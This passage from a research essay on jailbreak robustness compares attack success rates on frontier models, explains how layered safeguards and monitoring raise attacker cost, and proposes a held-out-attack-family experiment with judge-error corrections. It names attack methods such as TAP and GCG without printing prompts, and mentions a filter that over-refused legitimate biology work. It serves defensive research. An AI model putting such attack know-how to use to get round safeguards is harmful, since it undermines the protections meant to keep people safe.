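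A greater limitation is that all 1,500 attacks were static. Timm and colleagues left out methods that search for attacks against the live system because of their cost, but noted that these can be especially effective against the most robust targets. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, had announced one such method in February 2026 and said it produced universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems of the time. The leaderboard is therefore good evidence that Grok and Gemini were weak, but much weaker evidence of how strong Claude and GPT were.

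### Claude under adaptive attack

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested static and adaptive attacks on Anthropic's models. It used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from cybersecurity to misinformation. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models classified the reply as harmful.

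| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static disguises, such as encodings | 0.17% | 0.04% | – |
| One persuasive rewrite, without feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| TAP (repeated rewriting with feedback) | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The table exaggerates the gap between static and adaptive attacks, because the static rate counts each request's six disguises separately, while each TAP run makes several attempts and counts once. But even if every static success was on a different request, the disguises would have broken only 1.0% of requests on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5. TAP broke at least 8 times as many on Opus and 23 times as many on Fable.

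Fable 5 resisted TAP better than Opus 4.8 mostly because it replied less often. It responded to 56% of attempts, while Opus responded to 91%. When the models did reply, TAP succeeded 9.7% of the time on Fable 5 and 10.1% on Opus. A model that replies less often may be better at spotting attacks, or it may also turn away more harmless requests. Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, did worst, but Franco used a different attacker model against it, so it is uncertain whether Fable 5.1 is actually less robust.

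These results are compatible with Fable 5's success on the leaderboard. A universal jailbreak has to work on most requests in a dangerous field, while TAP writes a new prompt for each request, and that prompt only has to work on that request. Many of Franco's requests also concern milder harms, and developers may have built fewer protections against those.

Anthropic reported that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers took part in thousands of hours of red-teaming before Fable 5's release, and that no one found a universal jailbreak. But it also said that perfect resistance is probably not possible for any developer at present.

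Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and three days later the US government restricted access to it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* (2026), the reported reason was that Amazon had found a way to make the model search for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called this jailbreak narrow, withdrew the model for all users, and brought it back on July 1 with a new system for detecting jailbreaks. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 about two weeks after its return, so its result applies to the model with the new detection system.

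There is no standard way to weigh a narrow jailbreak against a universal one. Anthropic has proposed a severity scale for this, partly so that developers and governments can discuss such cases in the same terms.

### Why layered systems can't be credited to one route

Commercial systems can combine refusal training with filters on prompts and replies, and with monitors that read the model's reasoning or activations. Timm and colleagues attribute the two strongest results to more than a year of work on these layers of defense. But they could see only whether a harmful answer came out, so they couldn't tell which layer had stopped the attacks that failed.

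Suppose refusal training misses 10% of attacks and a filter misses 10% of the resulting harmful answers. Then 1% of attacks succeed. A better-trained model that misses 2% of attacks, paired with a filter that misses half of the harmful answers, has the same 1% success rate. An outside tester who measures only that rate can't tell the two systems apart.

A single layer of defense can also combine data coverage and objective design, as the successive versions of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers did. The success of Fable 5's safeguards is therefore evidence for a combination of methods, and it doesn't show how much broader data or a better objective contributed.

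The layers also blocked legitimate work, which FAR.AI's dollar figures don't include, and some of the system's early security came from that blocking. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a deliberately broad biology filter so that it could release the model sooner, then spent several weeks rewriting the filter's rules to let more harmless uses through.

### What a higher cost buys

A defense can be useful even if a determined attacker will eventually beat it. The UK AI Security Institute found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks, while testing biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the institute has broken every leading system it tested. But over six months, the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. UK Tech News (2025) describes the same trend in the institute's public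 report as a roughly 40-fold improvement.

The extra time matters most when the developer is watching. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and each failed attempt leads the developer to block the attacker with probability $d$. The chance that the attacker succeeds before being blocked is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,d}$$

If $p$ is 1% and $d$ is 5%, the chance is about 17%. If a better defense lowers $p$ to 0.1%, the chance falls to about 2%. Without monitoring, the attacker would eventually succeed in either case. A defense that only slows attackers down can prevent most attacks when failed attempts are risky, although an attacker who can open new accounts will get more tries.

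Nasr and colleagues argue that a defense isn't truly secure if an attacker can overcome it with a day's use of a computing cluster. That is a good reason not to call such a defense robust, but the delay it causes may still help against attackers with less money, skill or patience.

How much a higher attack cost helps also depends on which other models attackers can use. An attacker who can't afford to break Fable 5 can turn to Grok, or to a model with public weights, whose developer can't block anyone. Davies reports that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. The cost can also fall quickly as agents automate the search for jailbreaks. Once somebody publishes a working jailbreak, others can use it without paying to find it until the developer blocks it.

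## How could the question be settled by experiment?

The published comparisons of the two routes either test models on attacks that resemble the training data or vary only one route at a time. A fair experiment would vary both data coverage and objective design on the same models, then test those models on attack families not used in training or tuning. Image-classifier researchers faced the same problem earlier, and their methods are a good starting point.

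### Unseen attacks on image classifiers

In the first version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained 48 image classifiers against eight attacks at various strengths and tested how well the protection carried over to other attacks. Some attacks changed pixels slightly, while others warped the image or added fog or snow. The score for each attack was the model's accuracy under it, as a percentage of the best accuracy achieved by training on that attack. A score of 100 on an unseen attack would mean the model did as well as the best model trained on it.

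The table shows models trained against an attack that can change every pixel by up to a fixed amount.

| Pixel limit in training | Score on the training attack | Average score on six other attacks | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 7.3 | 14.0 | 86.7% |
| 1 | 46.4 | 30.7 | 86.2% |
| 4 | 72.1 | 42.3 | 83.9% |
| 16 | 89.1 | 37.5 | 74.5% |
| 32 | 88.1 | 31.8 | 70.8% |

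Raising the limit from 4 to 16 improved the score on the training attack by 17 points but lowered the average on the other attacks by nearly 5. The drop in ordinary accuracy could explain part of that loss, but testing only the training attack would have missed the loss entirely. The strength of the test attack also mattered. One model seemed to resist mild image warping but failed under stronger warping.

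In a later version of the paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) built 19 attacks, kept eight for the main test and left the other eleven for tuning defenses. Defenders may not use the test attacks at all. The quantity of interest is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D},\;A\sim\mathcal{A}}\Big[\min_{x'\in S_x^A}\mathbf{1}\{f(x')=y\}\Big]$$

Here $A$ is an attack drawn from the reserved collection $\mathcal{A}$, and $S_x^A$ is the set of images it can make from image $x$. The bracket is 1 if the classifier $f$ gives the right label $y$ for every image in this set and 0 otherwise. The result depends on which attacks the testers put in the collection.

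An average over attacks can also hide a complete failure against one of them. One large classifier was right on 19.2% of images on average, but on 0% when the attack worked through JPEG compression. An adversarially trained classifier had a similar average of 22.3%, but scored 39.0% against the JPEG attack and 2.5% against one that overlays colored shapes.

Kaufmann and colleagues also combined the two routes. On small color photographs, accuracy against unseen attacks was 15.0% with data augmentation alone, 37.3% with adversarial training alone and 45.1% with both. The combination was also more accurate on unattacked photographs than adversarial training alone. But the comparison didn't include a model trained without either method, so it can't show whether the two reinforced each other.

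### A formal account of the unforeseen attacker

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, ask when protection should carry over. Let $S(x)$ be the versions of an input $x$ that the training attacks can produce, and $T(x)$ the versions that the real attacker can produce. The attacker is unforeseen if $T(x)$ contains everything in $S(x)$ and more. Write $L_S$ and $L_T$ for the expected worst-case losses under each, and $\hat{L}_S$ for the loss measured on the training set. Then

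$$L_T - \hat{L}_S = \underbrace{(L_T - L_S)}_{\text{new attacks}} + \underbrace{(L_S - \hat{L}_S)}_{\text{new inputs}}$$

Hu and colleagues' sum of coverage and search errors keeps the permitted perturbations fixed, so it has no counterpart to the term for new attacks. Dai and colleagues bound that term. Let $h(x)$ be the features that a network computes from $x$, and define their variation as the largest distance that an attacker can create between them, averaged over inputs:

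$$V(h,T) = \mathbb{E}\max_{x_1,x_2\in T(x)}\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|$$

If the loss changes at a rate of at most $\rho$ as the network's outputs change, and the outputs change at a rate of at most $\sigma$ as the features change, then

$$L_T - L_S \le \rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T)$$

The worst input in $S(x)$ and the worst in $T(x)$ both belong to $T(x)$, so their features differ by at most the variation, and their losses differ by at most $\rho\sigma$ times the variation. With $\rho\sigma = 2$ and a variation of 0.05, new attacks can raise the loss by at most 0.1.

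Nobody can measure $V(h,T)$ without the new attacks, so Dai and colleagues assume that features which barely change under the training attacks can't change much under new ones. This could easily be false for language models. A model's activations may hardly change when a gibberish suffix is added to a prompt, but still change a lot when the prompt's tense is changed.

The theory nevertheless suggests changing the objective to penalize variation under the training attacks. When Kaufmann and colleagues added this penalty to an existing form of adversarial training, accuracy against unseen attacks rose from 26.2% to 29.5%. The theory also suggests recording, in any experiment on language models, how far each new attack moves each trained model's activations.

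### Why language models are harder to test

Image researchers can check an evaluation by removing all limits on the attacker, who could then swap one picture for another. If a defense still appears to work, the evaluation is faulty. Schwinn and colleagues point out that this check doesn't work for language models, because automatic attacks often fail even on undefended models. They suggest instead testing attacks on a model fine-tuned to withhold a secret key unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger. A successful attack is then known to exist, and no judge is needed to recognize it. An attack program that can't find such triggers would be a poor measure of robustness.

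Schwinn and colleagues also discuss the main objection to simple, controlled tests, which is that they can miss real weaknesses. People rather than an automated search discovered the past-tense weakness, so a good experiment needs both human and automated attackers.

Small differences in software can be mistaken for differences in robustness. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran GCG on the same Llama-3.1 8B model with several reasonable settings. With a system prompt, the attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, depending on details such as chat formatting and numerical precision. Without a system prompt, it fell to 47%. If one paper tests a data-coverage defense and another tests a new objective, such details alone could easily produce a 14-point gap between their results.

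Rando and colleagues add that developers update commercial models without notice, which makes results impossible to reproduce. A comparison of training methods should therefore use fixed models with public weights, even though commercial systems matter more in practice.

### A proposed experiment

The proposed experiment would cross three levels of data coverage with four objectives, for 12 combinations.

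The levels of coverage are:

- plain harmful requests
- the same requests in the form that one attack family gives them
- the same requests divided among five attack families

The objectives would be ordinary refusal training, continuous adversarial training, latent adversarial training and circuit breakers. Circuit breakers train on harmful answers, so the attack prompt would be placed before the answer. Every combination would use the same requests and the same number of examples, so that coverage refers to the variety of the data and not the amount. Plain requests with ordinary refusal training would be the control that Hu and colleagues' two-by-two comparison lacked.

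The experiment would then proceed as follows:

1. Choose three base models of different sizes, and harmful requests that all three refuse when asked plainly.
2. Hold out each of the six main attack families in turn. Train on the other five, or on one of them, and test on the one left out.
3. Tune every method on human-written jailbreaks, which serve only for tuning, and then freeze the settings.
4. Repeat each training run with five random seeds.
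5. Test the frozen models again after six and twelve months, with attacks that researchers have published in the meantime.
6. Give human teams and automated attackers full knowledge of selected models, and a fixed budget for breaking each one.

Each objective needs only one model trained on plain requests, because that model can be tested on all six families. Training on a single family requires two models, one trained on suffixes and another trained on rewritings for the test in which suffixes are held out. Training on five families requires six models, one for each held-out family. The total is nine models per objective, or 36 across the four objectives. Repeating this with three base models and five seeds requires 540 training runs.

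For the faster training methods, testing would take more compute than training. Only the models trained without suffixes need the suffix test, and there are 12 of these for each base model and seed, or 180 overall. Testing each one on 500 requests would take about 30,000 chip-hours, at the 20 minutes per attack that Mazeika and colleagues reported for GCG. A smaller pilot could drop one base model and two of the objectives.

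*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) shows that holding out each attack family in turn is practical. Its researchers trained a detector for prompts that try to extract a system's hidden instructions, each time excluding one of four attack families from both training and validation. The detector caught 99.98% of the excluded attacks on average, with no false alarms. Either the detector generalized extremely well or the four families were very similar, and the held-out test can't establish which.

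### Matching what the methods cost

Hu and colleagues gave all their trained models the same number of weight updates, but this doesn't equalize computation. Continuous adversarial training runs 20 search steps per update, which adds about 20 passes through the network that ordinary refusal training doesn't need. Broad data also takes a lot of computation to generate. A thousand suffix examples, at 20 minutes each, would take over 300 chip-hours. A fair compute budget would include both the search steps and the data generation, and training for each method could end early if more of it didn't help.

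Researchers could train each combination with several weights on the retain set and plot attack success against over-refusal, rather than relying on a single over-refusal figure. They could then compare attack success at the same level of over-refusal, such as five percentage points above the base model's, excluding models that lost more than a point on general ability tests. Hu and colleagues plotted such a curve for inpainting and XSTest, but the comparison needs one for every held-out attack family.

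The attacks also need to be compared at an equal number of attempts. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compared a genetic search with attacks written by a language model. Against a prompt that reminds the target model to refuse, the genetic search succeeded 75% of the time and the language model's attacks succeeded 7% of the time. But the search typically tried 720 candidates per request, while the language model tried 24, so the gap could come from the kind of attack or from the number of attempts. Reporting success after 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts would help separate the two.

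### Deciding whether a family is new

Rando and colleagues note that there is no universal standard for what counts as a novel attack. For example, asking a model to repeat a harmful passage produces harmful text without revealing a new weakness. Three kinds of evidence can help determine whether an attack is novel.

Two attacks are most clearly related when they share a generator. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which tests jailbreak detectors, uses a collection of twelve attack families, but three are versions of one persuasion attack with prompts written by different models. PAIR and TAP, also in the collection, are closely related too. Holding out one version of an attack while training on the others would test very little, so testers should group related attacks together and fix the groups before seeing any results. Because published taxonomies disagree, they could also repeat the analysis with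 a second grouping.

Another kind of evidence is how much training on one family protects against another. Let $r_B$ be the success rate of family $B$ on a base model, $r_{B|A}$ its rate after training on family $A$, and $r_{B|B}$ its rate after training on $B$ itself. The share of the achievable protection that carries over is

$$t(A\to B) = \frac{r_B - r_{B|A}}{r_B - r_{B|B}}$$

If the three rates are 70%, 50% and 10%, a third of the protection carries over, because the rate falls by 20 points instead of 60. Kang and colleagues' score similarly compares a model with one trained on the test attack.

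Excluding every family with high transfer would be circular, though, because transfer is what a successful defense is supposed to achieve. This would discard the evidence for generalization. Testers should measure transfer on a separate reference model with ordinary refusal training and use it to describe how hard a test is, not to decide which tests to include.

Two attack families can also break different requests. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, 20 of 300 attempts got past the refusal reminder with both attacks, 205 with the genetic search alone and 2 with the language model alone. Against a separate guard model, the genetic search succeeded 3% of the time and the language model about 19%. The guard therefore looked strongest against the genetic search but was the most sensitive to a change of attack family. The attacks' unequal budgets make these overlaps hard to interpret,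 but they can't explain why the language model did better against the guard with fewer attempts.

The third kind of evidence is the distance between training and test prompts. Hu and colleagues converted attack prompts into vectors with a sentence-embedding model and computed the average cosine similarity between them. Prompts from their diffusion model were the most varied, with an average similarity of 0.178, lower than for GCG or Best-of-N. The same calculation between training and test prompts would give a rough measure of how novel the test prompts are.

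Similar sentence vectors don't guarantee similar behavior, however. A past-tense request shares almost all its words and most of its meaning with the original, yet models treat the two very differently. Distances between the base model's activations, recorded before any defense training, would probably be more informative. Testers could plot each defense's success rate against these distances. A defense that only recognizes near copies should get worse quickly as the distance grows.

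### How test material leaks into training

The most obvious leak is a test set that also appears in training, as XSTest did for circuit breakers. The experiment would need to test every method on the same set of harmless prompts, which none of them had used before.

Harmful requests leak from training into testing in the same way. Beyer and colleagues show that an adversarially trained model looks more robust when the test requests come from the same dataset as the training requests, or from a similar one. The topic and phrasing may be familiar to the model even when the attack family is new. Testers should therefore hold out requests as well as attack families, and report results for familiar and new requests separately.

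An attack set with many prompts may contain few distinct requests. *Beyond AUROC* reports that the prompts in one published set all made the same request and differed mainly in their suffixes. The paper introduces a replacement with 850 different requests, no duplicates, and no overlap between calibration and test data.

The final test also needs a judge that no method used in training. Hu and colleagues used StrongREJECT, an automatic judge, both to choose the most effective training prompts and to score the final tests. A model trained this way may learn to avoid whatever that judge scores as harmful. Rando and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a defense uses the judge as its own filter and gets a perfect score by definition.

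Testers can't remove every leak of test material into training data, because developers rarely disclose what their base models trained on. A base model may already have seen published jailbreaks and refusals to them. Using the same base models throughout reduces this problem, since all 12 combinations start with the same advantage. Attacks published after the base model's release are a cleaner test if they differ in kind from earlier ones. Beyer and colleagues propose releasing new held-out sets regularly, for example every quarter.

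### How many requests and how many runs

Most published tests are too small to detect moderate differences. Beyer and colleagues list studies that used 40, 50, 100 or 159 requests. If a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ requests breaks, an approximate 95% interval for the true rate is

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

If an attack succeeds on 36 of 100 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 27% to 45%. The formula fails when there are no successes, because it gives an interval of zero width. If the true success rate were $q$, the chance of seeing no successes in 100 requests would be $(1-q)^{100}$, which equals 5% when $q$ is about 3%. A model that resists the attack on all 100 requests could therefore still have a true failure rate of about one request in 33.

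Comparing two models takes more data than measuring one. Testers would need about 680 requests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 15% and 10%. Using the same requests for both models can reduce that number, because some requests are more likely to succeed than others whatever the defense.

Testing whether the routes reinforce each other requires comparing four success rates instead of two, which doubles the number of requests needed per combination to detect an effect of the same size. With rates around 20%, 500 requests per combination would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point interaction. Over-refusal is much easier to measure because each harmless prompt needs only one reply, so a test with 2,000 prompts is feasible. At a refusal rate of 5%, its margin of error would be about one point.

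Testing on more requests doesn't reduce the uncertainty caused by variation between training runs. If changing the random seed typically shifts a model's success rate by 10 points, a single run has that uncertainty even with a million test requests, while averaging five runs reduces it to about 4.5 points. *MixAT* reports large differences between seeds, which suggests that this is a realistic concern. The analysis should treat runs, requests and base models as separate sources of variation, because 500 requests to each of five copies of a model are not 2,500 independent tests.

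Finally, the experiment needs to report results for each held-out attack family separately. A defense that stops five families completely and always fails against the sixth has an average attack success rate of 17%, the same as a defense that fails a sixth of the time against each family. An attacker who knows about the weak family would succeed every time against the first defense.

### Errors made by the judge

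An imperfect judge distorts every success rate. In *JailMeter* (2026), the HarmBench evaluation method classified 79.7% of replies correctly and found 80.8% of the successful jailbreaks, but only 52.7% of the replies it flagged were real successes. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 21% of the failures. If $s$ is the share of real successes that a judge catches and $f$ the share of failures that it flags, testers can estimate the true rate from the observed one:

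$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}} - f}{s - f}$$

An observed rate of 36% would become $(0.36-0.21)/(0.81-0.21) = 25\%$, and a perfect defense would appear to fail 21% of the time. *JailMeter* and HarmBench disagree partly because *JailMeter* requires a complete answer, while HarmBench counts a clear attempt.

The correction works only if the judge has the same error rates on every model. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing the style of replies could raise the share of harmful ones a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. If two models both fail on 30% of requests, but the judge catches 90% of one model's failures and 66% of the other's, the observed failure rates would be 27% and about 20%. Circuit breakers are a particular concern because they often make a model produce gibberish, which judges may handle differently from ordinary refusals.

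False alarms accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, an attack with 1,000 attempts per request will appear to succeed on 63% of requests even if it never produces anything harmful.

There is evidence that this happens in practice. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), human labelers rated as harmful only 1,437 of 6,642 replies that StrongREJECT had scored above 0.5, the same threshold that Hu and colleagues used. Four other judges did little better than chance on average. The replies were unusually hard to judge because one judge had already flagged them all. These figures therefore exaggerate the errors on ordinary replies, but an attack that keeps the highest-scoring of many replies selects for the same hard cases.

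The remedy is to have people label a random sample of replies for each objective and each attack family, without knowing which model wrote them. The sample should include replies that the judge passed as safe. *A Coin Flip for Safety* labeled only flagged replies, so it couldn't measure how many harmful ones StrongREJECT missed. In similar checks, *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) compared judges on models with and without defenses, and *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) examined whether judges' errors vary between attack families. Results could depend heavily on this step, since two judges in the past-tense study differed by 42 points on one model.

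### What each view predicts

The experiment is worth running only if the two views imply different results. The predictions below are for held-out attack families and assume equal over-refusal, capability and compute.

| View | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Data coverage matters most | Training on five families beats training on plain requests under every objective, and changing the objective adds little | Broader training lowers success for the training families but not for held-out ones |
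| Objective design matters most | A new objective helps even with plain requests, and adding families adds little | The gain disappears at equal over-refusal, or appears only for suffixes and random variations |
| The routes reinforce each other | Broader data helps more when combined with a new objective | The combination does no better than the separate gains imply |
| Neither gives lasting protection | Adaptive attackers break all the models at similar cost | Some models consistently take many times more effort to break |

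Testers need to define "reinforce" before they see the results. Let $r_{00}$ be the success rate with neither route, $r_{10}$ with broader data, $r_{01}$ with a new objective and $r_{11}$ with both. A simple measure of the interaction is

$$I = r_{10} + r_{01} - r_{00} - r_{11}$$

which is positive if the combination lowers the rate by more than the two separate reductions added together. Suppose the rates are 80%, 40%, 40% and 20%. Then $I$ is −20 points, which suggests that the routes overlap. But each route halves the success rate whether or not the other is present, so in relative terms they work independently. Relative reductions are probably the better choice here, because a route can't remove failures that the other has already removed.

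A best-of-all rate can show an interaction even when neither route makes the other work better against any attack. Suppose two attacks each break every request, and broader data completely stops one while a new objective completely stops the other. The best-of-all rate is 100% with neither route, 100% with either one alone and 0% with both, so $I$ is 100 points. Some of the large interaction in Hu and colleagues' two-by-two comparison probably arose this way. To support the claim that the routes reinforce each other, an experiment must therefore find an interaction within individual held-out families.

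The formal account also suggests a way to test why a method works. If Dai and colleagues' assumption holds for language models, the models whose activations vary least under the training attacks should also have the least variation under held-out attacks, and should fail less often. If low variation in training didn't predict robustness to new families of attacks, developers would have little reason to train for it, even if one method that did so happened to score well.

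The result could well be mixed. A new objective might protect against random variations while only broader data protects against fluent rewritings, or the better route might depend on model size. The design could detect such patterns because it reports results separately for each attack family and base model. It would then answer a narrower question than which route is better, but one more useful to a developer deciding what to add to a particular defense.
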